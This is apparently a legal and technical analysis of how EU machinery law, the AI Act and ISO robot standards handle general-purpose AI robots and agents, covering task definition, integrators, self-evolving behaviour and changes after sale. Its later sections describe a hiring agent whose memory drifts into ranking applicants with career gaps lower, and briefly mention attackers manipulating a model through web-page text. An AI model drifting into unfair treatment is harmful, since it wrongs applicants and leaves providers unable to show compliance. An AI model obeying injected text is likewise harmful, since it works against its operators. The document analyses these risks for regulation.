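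This goes too far. The maker of the workshop robot cannot predict which shelf the robot will use, but it can easily predict that the robot will sometimes put something flammable near something hot while tidying up. Risk assessment depends much more on foreseeing kinds of hazard than on foreseeing exact steps. Osmond and Jego also weaken their own case when they discuss the UK's data protection regulator. They argue that an agent's purpose cannot be too wide independently of its programming, because its instructions and the tools it can access strictly limit it. If so, a developer who chooses the tools can foresee a good deal about what could go wrong.

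The solvent plan is still the maker's responsibility under machinery law, even though it fits neither definition. The maker must identify the hazards that the machine may generate within its limits, which include clearing a bench. The maker must also build the control system so that errors in its logic do not lead to hazardous situations. The general duty to remove or reduce hazards applies even if, as a maker could argue, the software ran exactly as designed and merely produced a bad plan.

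Foreseeable misuse is the part of the assessment that makes a manufacturer think beyond its own instructions, so it is a practical weakness that the definition covers only human behaviour. The AI Act's wider definition also includes misuse resulting from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. That would matter if a scheduling agent, rather than the owner, gave the workshop robot its commands. The AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law by August 2028 could bring in the wider wording, but only for high-risk AI. Under the current rules, high-risk AI does not include the model that steers the robot.

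### The "defined task and movement space" rule

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III seems to have been written for this situation. It applies to machines that have "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can act with some autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause it to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear which machines this covers. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the term could mean only AI that keeps learning after deployment, or could also include AI that finished learning before the sale. Under the narrower reading, a workshop robot with a fixed model might be covered only because it stores what it learns about the shop's layout.

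The movement space is the easier half of the rule, because an engineer can check a boundary without knowing the task. The European Union's regulation has further requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machinery with an autonomous mode that ensures its essential safety functions in its travel and working area without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are necessary. Its movement must also take account of the risks in the area where it is meant to work. The workshop robot's scanner serves this purpose, and the maker could add a map of the shop with borders that the robot does not cross.

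The task is harder to pin down, because the regulation does not say who defines it or when. If the maker defines it before the sale as "general assistance in a workshop", it covers almost everything the robot does indoors, and the rule has little effect. If the authorities insisted on a much narrower definition, the rule would amount to a ban on robots that take open-ended requests.

Alternatively, the owner's command could define the task. A robot told to clear the bench would then break the rule if it drove into the yard and started washing a car, but not if it put solvent above a heater, because that is a way of clearing the bench. On this reading, the rule prohibits a robot from straying from its task but not from doing the task dangerously.

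The recitals suggest that the European Union's legislators had in mind tasks defined by the maker. Recital 12 describes the more advanced machines that had recently reached the market as "working on defined tasks and in structured environments", though able to "learn to perform new actions in this context". A robot arm that picks parts from a bin and learns a better grip would fit this description. Recital 21, on partly completed machinery, explains a specific application as "the well-defined operations for which the product is designed".

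Recital 12 then describes future machines that can solve problems, adapt and work in unstructured environments such as construction sites. The legislators did not mention machines without a set job, but they concluded that the regulation should cover the safety risks of new digital technologies, so it is hard to argue that they meant to exclude or ban such machines.

A maker could give the rule some effect by defining several tasks in advance. Under another part of Annex III, a machine with operating modes that require different protective measures must have a selector that can be locked in each mode, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The workshop robot might have an everyday mode for tools and timber, and a separate mode for chemicals in which it moved more slowly, accepted only closed containers and responded only to trained staff. Each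 command would then fall within a task that the maker had assessed. The robot would be less general than advertised, and it would still need to recognise a chemical when it was in everyday mode.

The duty to cover foreseeable evolution adds less than it seems to. A risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour, and recital 32 extends this to software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. Suppose the robot learns over several months that the shelf above the heater is usually empty, and starts putting things there. The manufacturer meant it to learn the layout, so should have considered this hazard. But if the model picks that shelf on the robot's first day, its behaviour has not evolved, and the manufacturer's responsibility depends on the ordinary duties about hazards and control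 systems.

### Where the standards stop

Harmonised standards would normally turn a phrase like "defined task" into criteria an engineer can check. So far, the international standards relevant to these robots either exclude open-ended behaviour or assume that someone has described the application.

ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report on machine learning in machinery from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), sets the clearest boundary. It shows how to include machine learning in a risk assessment if the system is meant to act within specific limits. It does not apply to systems "designed to act beyond specified limits that can result in unpredictable effects", or to safety systems that use AI, such as sensors that protect people. The guidance may help the maker of the workshop robot if they set firm limits on loads, objects and places, but they can hardly rely on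 it if the only limit is the user's judgment.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose second part covers the finished installation. The February 2025 edition (ISO, 2025) deals with hazards when people use the robot as intended, and under specified conditions of misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. Its contents list includes clauses on the characteristics of robot applications, "use and limits" and setting the payload. The standard suits the palletiser well, but it suits the workshop robot badly because it does not cover hazards from the mobility of an arm on a mobile platform, from dangerous loads such as acids, or from public access.

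Newer standards are on the way, and most of them were at an early stage in ISO's catalogue in June 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots | Working draft (June) |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively, including two-legged ones | Committee draft (June) |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft (June) |
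| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots | Final approval stage (September) |

The September status comes from *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), in which the French trade site Le Fil Robotique summarizes a buyer's guide. The guide looked at five ISO texts on humanoid and legged mobile robots and found that none had been published.

The drafts still assume that the robot's use has been described. ISO's draft for balancing robots covers intended use and specified, reasonably foreseeable misuse. That draft and ISO's draft for mobile robots both cover the robot itself and leave the integration of applications to a second part that has not yet been written. For a general-purpose robot, most of the difficulty lies in that second part.

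The standards also divide robots by where they work. The drafts for balancing and mobile robots define an industrial environment as a workplace where the public has no access or only restricted access. The existing ISO 13482 does not address robots in industrial settings, according to the ISO proposal that led to the work on balancing robots. A workshop robot may therefore move from one standard to another if the owner of a repair shop starts letting customers walk through the back room. Le Fil Robotique advises companies to settle where a humanoid will work, what it will do, with whom and in what conditions before talking to a manufacturer. That is sensible for a factory buying one robot for one line, but a joiner who buys a robot for general use cannot describe its work that way.

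### Writing an operating domain for each use

Another approach is to keep the general model but describe the conditions in which it should work for each use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrowed the idea from automated driving, where an "operational design domain" might limit a car to certain roads, weather and times of day. Khlaaf argues that the risks of general models have become intractable to evaluate because the models have too many possible applications and no defined operating envelope. Khlaaf therefore recommends that developers and auditors select an application, describe its operating conditions under a set of standard categories, and look for hazards arising from those conditions and their interactions.

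One of Khlaaf's examples treats biased text from a language model as a hazard with "critical" severity and a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. That likelihood means little unless the model's use is specified, because a model that screens job applicants harms people more often than an equally biased one that drafts birthday cards.

Driving also shows that a system can receive part of its task after the sale and still have precise safety requirements. A passenger chooses the destination, but Khlaaf gives a requirement that holds for every trip. The car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car's makers can write this requirement in advance because the activity is always driving. The maker of the workshop robot can write some such requirements,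 for example that the robot must never place a container above a heat source, but has no single activity from which to derive a full set.

Khlaaf's proposal therefore gets around the second premise by defining much of the task in advance. For the office agent, the domain might be ordering packaging from EU suppliers, for less than 500 euros per order, with no access to factory software. A developer could test the agent thoroughly within that domain. But the firm would then have a purchasing agent built on a general-purpose model, not a general-purpose agent, and each further use would need its own domain and assessment.

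Even a single domain is hard to specify completely. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call this "extremely challenging" for complex real-world systems. Experts can often list the parameters and their ranges, such as an aircraft's altitude, but sometimes find it almost impossible to specify in advance how the parameters affect one another.

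Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose deriving the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition x₁, x₂ and so on that belongs to the domain gets a bell-shaped function α₁, α₂ and so on, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The method scores any new condition x by combining them:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

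If two recorded conditions each give the new one 0.6 and the rest give it 0, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The new condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Developers set this threshold using held-back data, so that the method wrongly excludes only a small, chosen share of valid conditions. Conditions known to be outside must score below a lower limit. If one scores too high, the method narrows the function that contributes most to its score and checks again. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial benchmarks and a real aviation case.

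For the workshop robot, the method could provide a useful alarm, because a request unlike anything in the records would get a low score and the robot could stop and ask. But the method describes a condition as a list of continuous numbers, such as speed or weight, so two jars of the same weight on the same shelf get the same score even if one holds water and the other solvent. Somebody still has to decide that the contents matter and find a way to measure them. The method also needs existing records, so the robot would be least able to help with a job no one had tried before.

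## Who must define the task: manufacturer, integrator or user

Somebody has to write an operating domain, but with a general-purpose agent nobody is well placed to do it. The manufacturer knows the robot but has never seen the shop where it will work, and the shop's owner usually cannot carry out a risk assessment.

Industrial robotics has had this problem for decades. The same robot arm can weld car doors, paint chairs or stack cartons, and when it leaves the factory, its maker often doesn't know which job it will do. Another firm chooses the job later, assesses its risks and takes legal responsibility for the result. This arrangement is the best reply to the argument that existing rules cannot cover general-purpose agents, because that argument holds only if the task must be defined before the sale.

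### How the integrator model works

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a robot arm without a job is usually partly completed machinery, a category that the 2006 directive already had. For the palletiser, the scheme has five steps:

1. The arm's maker assesses the arm alone. It applies the safety requirements that it can meet without knowing the job, such as a reliable stop, and leaves out those that only the integrator can meet, such as the position of the fence. It records the result in its technical documentation.
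2. The maker delivers the arm with two documents. The declaration of incorporation lists the safety requirements that the arm meets, and forbids anyone to put it into service until the finished machine has its own declaration. The assembly instructions explain how to build the arm in safely, which tools may go on it, and known ways in which nobody should use it. The arm does not carry a CE mark as machinery.
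3. The food factory tells the integrator what it needs, including carton weights, pallet sizes, line speed and who will work nearby. Machinery law doesn't prescribe this document, but the integrator cannot set the machine's limits without the information.
4. The integrator assesses the whole installation, including hazards that arise only because the arm and the conveyor work together. Its technical file includes the arm's two documents and the declaration of conformity for any part that has one, such as a separately sold gate switch.
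5. The integrator signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and hands over the palletiser with its instructions for use. It is now the manufacturer of the palletiser, while the arm's maker remains responsible for the arm.

The second part of ISO 10218 guides the integrator through step 4, covering the cell layout, the guards, the reliability each safety function needs, and the checks on the finished installation. The 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" for an arm that works without a fence, because whether people can safely stand beside it depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that moves slowly enough to hand someone a carton may still be too dangerous when it holds a knife.

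If a factory's own engineers buy an arm and build the palletiser without an integrator, the factory becomes the manufacturer, because the regulation includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. The factory then needs the same risk assessment, technical file, declaration and CE mark as any other manufacturer. On its wording, the rule also covers private individuals. Oddly, a hobbyist who builds a machine around a bare arm therefore has the manufacturer's duties, while one who substantially modifies a finished machine for personal use is exempt.

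The model works because someone who knows the job assesses it before anyone uses the machine, and because the job then stays much the same for years. The factory spreads the cost of one assessment over millions of cartons.

### A short list of jobs for the workshop robot

The workshop robot is a finished machine, so its maker cannot pass the problem to an integrator by calling it partly completed.

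A dealer who sells the robot under its own name, or modifies it in a way that might affect its compliance, becomes the manufacturer. Suppose a dealer takes on this role for a joinery that wants the robot to do six jobs: fetching hand tools from a rack, carrying boards from the saw to the bench, sweeping, holding a board while glue sets, taking offcuts to a bin, and bringing closed glue bottles. The dealer sets up the robot to refuse everything else. Assuming an engineer needs 20 hours to assess each job, all six would take 120 hours, or three working weeks.

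That is a normal cost for an industrial installation, and the dealer has an advantage over the maker because its engineer can walk through the shop, notice that the solvent shelf is above the heater, and have someone move it. The reply succeeds for a deployment like this because the joinery has bought a machine with six known uses, even though the robot contains a general-purpose model.

### A new job every few minutes

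The scheme becomes unworkable if the joiner uses the robot as its maker advertises it. Suppose people in the shop give it 30 instructions a day, and each new kind of job still needs 20 hours of assessment.

| Share of instructions that need a new assessment | New assessments per day | Engineers needed, at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 30 | 75 |
| One in 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| One in 75 | 0.4 | 1 |

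Many instructions repeat earlier ones, so the top row is too pessimistic for a shop that has used its robot for a year. But even in the bottom row, the joinery employs a full-time engineer for one robot and waits two and a half days for each new job. Faster assessments would not make the scheme practical either. One engineer could assess 30 new jobs a day by spending 16 minutes on each, but nobody would wait 16 minutes for a drill they could fetch themselves in one minute.

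Sharing the work helps more. If the robot's maker assesses a job once and releases it to 1,000 shops as an add-on "skill", the 20 hours of work average 72 seconds per shop. But the maker's engineers have not seen those shops, so they must write the assessment around conditions the owner can check, such as a clear floor and no heater within two metres.

If another company sells the skill, machinery law may not treat that company as a manufacturer. The rules for interchangeable equipment, such as a tractor's plough, cover a "device" that the operator assembles with the machine. The definition of this equipment does not mention software, although the definition of a safety component does.

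An owner who only talks to the robot is not a manufacturer, because giving a command does not build a machine. A command probably does not modify one either, though that depends on the rules for changes after sale. Machinery law therefore leaves the manufacturer responsible for assessing tasks that only the owner knows about.

### What employers owe

An owner with employees has separate duties under Directive 2009/104/EC, the Work Equipment Directive, which sets minimum rules for the use of any machine, apparatus, tool or installation at work and takes effect through national laws. The employer must choose equipment that suits the work and the workplace conditions, minimise any remaining risks, and keep the equipment in good condition. If the equipment's safety depends on the installation, a competent person must inspect it after it is installed. The employer must also arrange inspections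 after events such as modifications and accidents.

Employers must also train the people who use the equipment and inform them about its conditions of use and about foreseeable abnormal situations. Workers who never use the robot but work near it must learn about the dangers that affect them.

Because these duties concern the work people actually do, they cover tasks the owner thinks of on the spot, without requiring a 20-hour assessment for each instruction. A joiner can ban the robot from handling chemicals, lock the solvent away and tape off the area around the heater. These rules cost little, require no knowledge of the model, and would have prevented the solvent fire. But they protect people only from hazards the joiner has thought of, and a joiner with four employees usually knows much less about robots than the maker does. A joiner who works alone generally has no duties under the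 directive, because it protects employees.

The directive also matters if a factory gives the office agent a login that lets it restart a conveyor remotely. The conveyor is work equipment, so the employer has to consider whether it is still safe for workers who clear jams. Under the Machinery Regulation, the line's manufacturer must also design the line so that connecting a remote device does not lead to a hazardous situation.

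### Who is the provider of the office agent

The AI Act has no software equivalent of partly completed machinery, but it does distinguish between the companies involved. Nannini and colleagues explain that the model's supplier and the agent's supplier may be different firms with different duties, and that the business using the agent is a "deployer" with duties of its own. For the office agent, these could be a large AI company, a start-up and the small firm.

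Article 25 can move the provider's duties from one firm to another. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, this happens when a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the original company is then no longer the provider of that particular system.

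Changing the purpose most closely matches the integrator model, since whoever chooses the job takes on the duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) takes the view that users of multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT define the intended purpose when they decide what the tool is for, and may take on a provider's obligations if that purpose is high-risk.

This view is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, under which the provider determines a system's purpose. If the start-up markets the office agent for general use, the agent is already high-risk under the Commission's draft. A small firm that asks it to rank job applicants therefore hasn't changed the agent's purpose, and the start-up remains the provider.

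If the start-up has clearly excluded recruitment as a use, the small firm may become the provider, but excluding high-risk uses will often also release the start-up from its duty to cooperate with the new provider. So for a general-purpose agent, the start-up will usually either remain the provider or have no duty to help the firm that replaces it.

Gardhouse and colleagues say the duty to cooperate partly solves the problem that no single company can manage an agent's risks alone. The duty seems likely to do less when only the agent's purpose changes. It could help more if a firm rebrands or substantially modifies an agent that is already high-risk. The amendment also made breaches punishable by fines.

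In any case, the idea of a single handover fits poorly with a product that its supplier keeps updating. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change frequently. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when the report came out in June.

### Responsibility without a view of the model

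The obvious objection to making the integrator or user responsible is that neither can see inside the model. The Machinery Regulation gives this objection some support. If sensor data controls an autonomous arm's safety-related operations, the maker must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities, limitations, data and testing. This description goes in the technical documentation, which the maker keeps for the authorities. The integrator receives the assembly instructions, which need not include anything comparable. In its declaration of incorporation, the maker also promises to send relevant information on request to national authorities, but not to the integrator.

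Article 25 of the AI Act partly fills this gap for high-risk systems by requiring a provider and its suppliers of models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Machinery is again an exception, since the article does not apply to AI that is high-risk because it is in a machine. The amendment also leaves Article 25 off the list of provisions that the new AI requirements for machinery must reflect. An integrator who buys a learning camera system to stop the palletiser would therefore have to negotiate for the information.

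Integrators have never been able to see inside an arm's controller, though, and the system has worked. They rely on figures from the arm's maker, such as its reach, its maximum load and how far it travels after a stop command. These figures are enough because the arm behaves the same way in a bakery as in a car plant. The joiner's dealer has no comparable figure for the model, such as how often it mistakes a jar of solvent for a jar of water, and reading the model's internal code would not supply one.

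The model's supplier could measure such error rates, but not for every setting. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks appear only once the model is working with particular tools in a particular environment, so nobody can complete the risk management before deployment. They also note that US software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto end-users, which undermines it when those users have little practical control. The joiner is in that position. The dealer with six jobs is better off because it can test the robot on those jobs in that shop.

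### Approving a range of uses in advance

The maker could instead get a range of jobs approved before the sale. The palletiser already works this way on a small scale. Its integrator assessed every stacking pattern on the menu and every carton up to 20 kilograms, so the operator can switch patterns without asking anyone.

A more developed example comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve planned changes together with the device, through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

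- A description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the company intends to make.
- A modification protocol, which sets out the data the company will use, how it will retrain the model, the tests and pass marks for each change, and how it will release updates and inform users.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

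Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs from two phone models. Its plan could allow it to add other phones, provided the software detects cancers at least as well in a set number of test images from each one. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of changes that the company can verify. Each change must keep the device within its intended use, so the company could not use this plan to start diagnosing eye disease.

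A robot maker could borrow the method by treating each new task as a planned change. "Any household task" would fail the first part of the method, which requires a specific description. A reviewer could not tell whether it included changing a light bulb or bathing a baby, or what a test would have to show in either case.

A manufacturer could test the robot on a random sample of real requests, but the sample might miss rare dangerous ones. If the robot completes 3,000 sampled tasks without a dangerous failure, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails dangerously in fewer than about one task in 1,000. Suppose, however, that one request in 10,000 involves an open tin of solvent, and the robot always handles it dangerously. A sample of 3,000 would include no such request about 74% of the time. With 1,000 robots each receiving 30 instructions a day, the failure would happen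 three times a day on average.

The maker should deliberately add solvent tasks to the sample. To do that, it has to know which tasks are dangerous, so it needs the list of hazards that defining the task as "any household task" was supposed to make unnecessary.

A narrower plan could work. The robot might start by carrying closed containers of up to two kilograms between surfaces that the owner has marked. The maker could add a new type of container whenever the robot passed 3,000 trials with it, which would take 50 hours at one minute each. The maker would test each type once for all its customers, and the robot would gradually become more general. The robot would have to reliably recognise and refuse requests outside the plan.

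The FDA reviews such a plan before the device goes on sale. The maker of the workshop robot could put one in its technical file today, but no outside body would have to agree that the range was narrow enough, because the robot is not on the list of machines that need closer scrutiny.

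## Self-evolving behaviour and changes after sale

The Machinery Regulation lists products that need closer scrutiny. Two entries on the list concern machine learning, and both depend on an undefined term, "self-evolving behaviour". A separate rule on substantial modification covers machines that change after sale. It works well for physical changes, such as fitting a new blade, but badly when the change is a new machine-learning model.

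### The two entries on machine learning

Part A of Annex I to the European Union's regulation lists the products that always need a notified body. Item 5 covers separately sold safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", use machine learning and ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machines with such systems built in. A separately sold camera unit that uses machine learning to spot people and stop a saw could fall under item 5, and the same technology built into a robot could fall under item 6.

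For item 6, the notified body examines only the built-in system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). If the maker of the workshop robot replaced the laser scanner with a learning camera, the notified body would check the camera system but not the model that decides where the solvent goes.

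The older list reflected what products were for, how people might misuse them and whether they protected people. In recital 54, EU legislators instead justified adding these systems on the grounds that their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data might make harm much more likely and more severe.

The criteria for future additions follow a similar logic. The Commission first judges whether a category presents a serious inherent risk, based on the probability and severity of harm. If so, the category belongs in Part A when at least one of four conditions holds:

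- Harmonised standards or common specifications are missing.
- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after protective measures.
- Manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, and market surveillance has not solved the problem.
- There is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new machinery or technologies.

Otherwise the category goes into Part B, where manufacturers may assess their own products if they follow suitable standards. The condition on uncertainty makes sense because a manufacturer can check its own press with well-established methods, but engineers have no equally settled way to estimate how often a trained detector will miss a person in an unfamiliar workshop. An outsider should therefore check the manufacturer's estimate.

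For robots steered by general-purpose models, a serious risk would be harder to show than uncertainty, because the Commission must consider accident data from at least the previous four years and a new kind of robot has little. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April session, describes a study of accident data on high-risk machinery. Stakeholders at the meeting wanted any additions to the list balanced by a review of existing entries for possible removal. A member state can speed up the process by reporting a concern about an unlisted category, which the Commission must then assess immediately.

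### Two readings of "self-evolving"

Intertek favours the wide reading, under which a system counts if its behaviour comes from machine learning, even if its parameters never change after sale. Its example is a frozen neural network that monitors factory equipment for anomalies and responds to patterns it has not seen before. In Intertek's view, the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the learning process, whenever it took place. In *Machine head*, Murphy (2026), an in-house lawyer at the automation company Pilz Ireland, also takes the entries to cover AI-based machine safety systems, without distinguishing those that have stopped learning.

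Launer and Karrasch (2026), two lawyers at Osborne Clarke, take the narrow reading in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*. They exclude any system that has finished its training and no longer develops.

Both sides can cite recital 55, which excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. In *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a talk for the German machine builders' association VDMA, Gorenflos López (2025) places such software at one extreme. At the other is software that can learn and whose functions nobody has defined exhaustively, with many gradations in between. A frozen detector belongs in the middle because it no longer learns, but its rules came from examples, so nobody programmed them in the ordinary sense.

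The wording favours the narrow reading. If training before the sale were enough, "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches" in the same entry. The regulation also describes a machine's behaviour as evolving during its lifecycle. But the regulation's purpose favours the wide reading, because a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning.

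The choice matters less for a separately sold camera that detects people, because Part B already lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Its manufacturer could avoid a notified body by applying suitable standards, but these may be hard to find because the European Commission planned to restrict the legal effect of existing standards where they do not cover the new AI safety requirements.

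For a camera built into the workshop robot, however, the choice of reading could determine which rules apply. If the camera's AI model is frozen, the narrow reading lets the maker assess the camera without a third party. It would also keep the camera out of the AI Act's high-risk category, so the AI requirements due by August 2028 would not apply to it.

The Commission's unfinished guide had not settled the question by November 2026, and it will not be binding. IBF Solutions reported that industry representatives had asked for a delay to requirements including those for self-evolving control systems, because the standards were late. In April the Commission foresaw no delay to the section that contains the requirements for self-evolving systems.

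### Why the planning model is not on the list

Neither reading covers the general-purpose model that steers the workshop robot, because both entries require a system that ensures a safety function, and in this robot the scanner does that.

| Part of the robot | Ensures a safety function? | In Part A, wide reading | In Part A, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner with a fixed program | Yes | No | No |
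| Built-in camera that stops the robot near people, frozen before sale | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same camera, still learning in the shop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose model that plans the work, with or without a memory | No | No | No |

This changes if the maker relies on the model for protection. Suppose the maker judges in its risk assessment that the danger from solvent is acceptable because the model has learned to keep flammable things away from heat. Keeping them apart is a protective measure, so the model arguably ensures a safety function. The model would be in Part A on the wide reading, and perhaps on the narrow one if its memory counts as continued learning. The maker therefore has a reason not to rely on the model. This is good if the maker adds a separate safeguard, but bad if it only leaves the model out of the paperwork.

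### The rules for changes after sale

Machinery law has two rules on changes. The first, in section 1.2.1 of the annex of safety requirements, binds the manufacturer. Control systems must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if the changes could lead to hazardous situations. Launer and Karrasch summarise this as a ban on shifting the limits of safety functions, such as the distance at which the scanner stops the robot. But the section states the rule twice, and the second version, which does not mention safety functions, could also cover a stored instruction about where to put tins.

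The second rule concerns substantial modification. A change is substantial only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has reached the market or entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The danger calls for a new guard or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

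A business that makes such a change becomes the manufacturer of the affected machine and must carry out a new conformity assessment. Murphy explains that under the old directive, companies largely had to judge for themselves which upgrades needed a new CE mark. The new definition is clearer, but the fourth condition excludes many dangerous software changes.

### Five changes to the workshop robot

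The table applies both rules to five events in the robot's life.

| Event | Example | Position in machinery law |
|---|---|---|
| New model version from the maker | Version 2 works faster and puts small items on high shelves | Foreseen change if the risk assessment covered it; otherwise substantial only if it needs new safety hardware or stability measures |
| New tool | The joiner fits a powered cutter that the instructions do not allow for | Substantial modification |
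| New standing instruction | "Every evening, clear the bench onto the top shelf" | Probably not a modification, but the maker must prevent dangerous rules |
| Memory written by the robot | "The jar with the blue lid holds water" | Foreseen change if the maker planned for memories; otherwise probably nothing |
| Skill downloaded by the user | A program from another company for feeding boards into a saw | Substantial if the robot and saw need a new safety link; otherwise often nothing |

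The cutter fits the definition best. It creates a cutting hazard that the maker never planned for. Slowing down near people is no longer enough because the blade has to stop when someone comes close, so the joiner must add a protective device and connect it to the robot's safety control system. The joiner then has a manufacturer's duties. Putting a soft brush in the same gripper would probably have no legal effect.

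The new model version is harder to classify, because the definition does not say when the manufacturer must have planned the change. If planning it the week before release were enough, no update from the manufacturer could be a substantial modification. Recital 32 suggests that the change must be planned by the time of sale, since it refers to updates foreseen at that point. A promise of "regular improvements" in the manual should be treated as weak evidence of such planning, because the manufacturer cannot assess a model that it has not yet trained. A plan with fixed tests and pass marks, like those the FDA approves for medical software, would be better evidence.

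Even an unplanned update may not meet the fourth condition. Suppose version 2 doubles the robot's speed from 0.5 to 1 metre per second. If the robot takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance grows from about 0.4 metres to 1 metre. The change is substantial if the maker has to add a second scanner and connect it to the safety control system, but apparently not if the maker only has to widen the existing scanner's stop zone, although the danger grows by the same amount in both cases.

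New robots sold with version 2 must still meet the safety requirements, and a manufacturer with reason to believe that its machines do not comply must correct, withdraw or recall them. The update may be hard to trace, though. The robot must collect evidence of changes to its installed software, but a planning model on the manufacturer's server can be updated without changing anything on the robot. The separate five-year log of uploaded versions covers only safety software.

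Someone who gives a robot an ordinary command uses it without modifying it. The same is probably true of a standing instruction, since the maker built the robot to accept such instructions, but the robot will keep following it. The maker can easily block "ignore the scanner when I'm in a hurry" by giving the model no access to the scanner. An instruction like "clear the bench onto the top shelf" is difficult to block because it is harmless until someone leaves solvent on the bench and turns on the heater below the shelf.

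A robot may correctly note what a jar contains, and then somebody fills the jar with solvent. The regulation gives a manufacturer's duties to the "natural or legal person" who carries out a substantial modification, but no person has modified the robot. Responsibility therefore depends on the manufacturer's original risk assessment, which must cover the intended evolution of the robot's behaviour. If the robot counts as self-evolving, it must also be possible to correct it at all times, which in practice should mean that the owner can read and delete its notes.

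By downloading a skill, the joiner could become the manufacturer without having written any of the software. A skill for feeding boards into a saw probably requires a link that stops the saw when the robot lets go or a person comes near, which would make the modification substantial. A skill for pouring varnish creates a risk of fumes and fire, but a lid, a tray and better ventilation might be enough to address it. None of these changes the safety control system, so that modification is probably not substantial.

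### The AI Act's test and untraceable drift

The AI Act's test suits software better. A change after the sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The test does not depend on whether the change requires a new guard. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment.

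This test will not help with the workshop robot, because the 2026 amendment moved high-risk AI in machines largely outside the AI Act. The Commission will add AI requirements to the annexes of the Machinery Regulation, but the definition of substantial modification is in Article 3, not in the annexes.

Suppose a provider sells an office agent for ranking job applicants, which makes it high-risk. The agent keeps notes on past decisions. After 200 applications, it notes that people with career gaps rarely get interviews and starts to rank them lower. The agent now treats applicants differently, although the provider has not released an update and the customer has not changed any settings.

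Nannini and colleagues count accumulating memories, learning from the current context and adjusting to feedback as forms of what the AI Act calls "adaptiveness". They see the difficulty with drift as telling where anticipated adaptation ends and substantial modification begins.

The finding that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply is convincing because the provider has to demonstrate compliance. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and keep the system's performance consistent. If it cannot tell when or why the agent's behaviour changed, it cannot show that the change stayed within what it assessed. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants might still be ranking them fairly, but the provider could not prove it. This legal argument does not depend on how much agents drift in practice.

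### Freezing the model and logging its inputs

A provider could reply that traceability is achievable. An agent's output depends on three things:

output = f(model, input, random numbers)

The input includes the user's request, the agent's memory and any data from cameras, websites or other tools. If the provider freezes the model, records everything else the decision depends on and makes the computation repeatable, an engineer can rerun any decision. In the job applicant example, the engineer could rank September's applications again using January's notes. If the applicants with career gaps move back up, the later notes caused the change, and the provider can remove them.

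Logging addresses the finding about untraceable drift well, and it does not require anyone to understand the model's internal workings. But it mainly helps investigate changes that have already happened. A complete log would show why the robot left the solvent above the heater, but only after the fire had occurred. The provider can test for drift before release by giving the agent many plausible histories, but it has to guess what customers' histories will contain.

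The surroundings can also change after the model is frozen. When somebody refills the blue-lidded jar, the robot's software and memory stay the same, so neither law's test for substantial modification applies. The office agent has the same problem when a supplier's website starts showing false prices.

A provider that rents its model from another company cannot freeze the model unless that company keeps the old version available. The provider may also not want to freeze it for long. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to provide security updates for at least five years, as Launer and Karrasch note. If attackers find a new way to manipulate the model through text on a web page, the provider may have to retrain it, and must then decide again whether the change is substantial.

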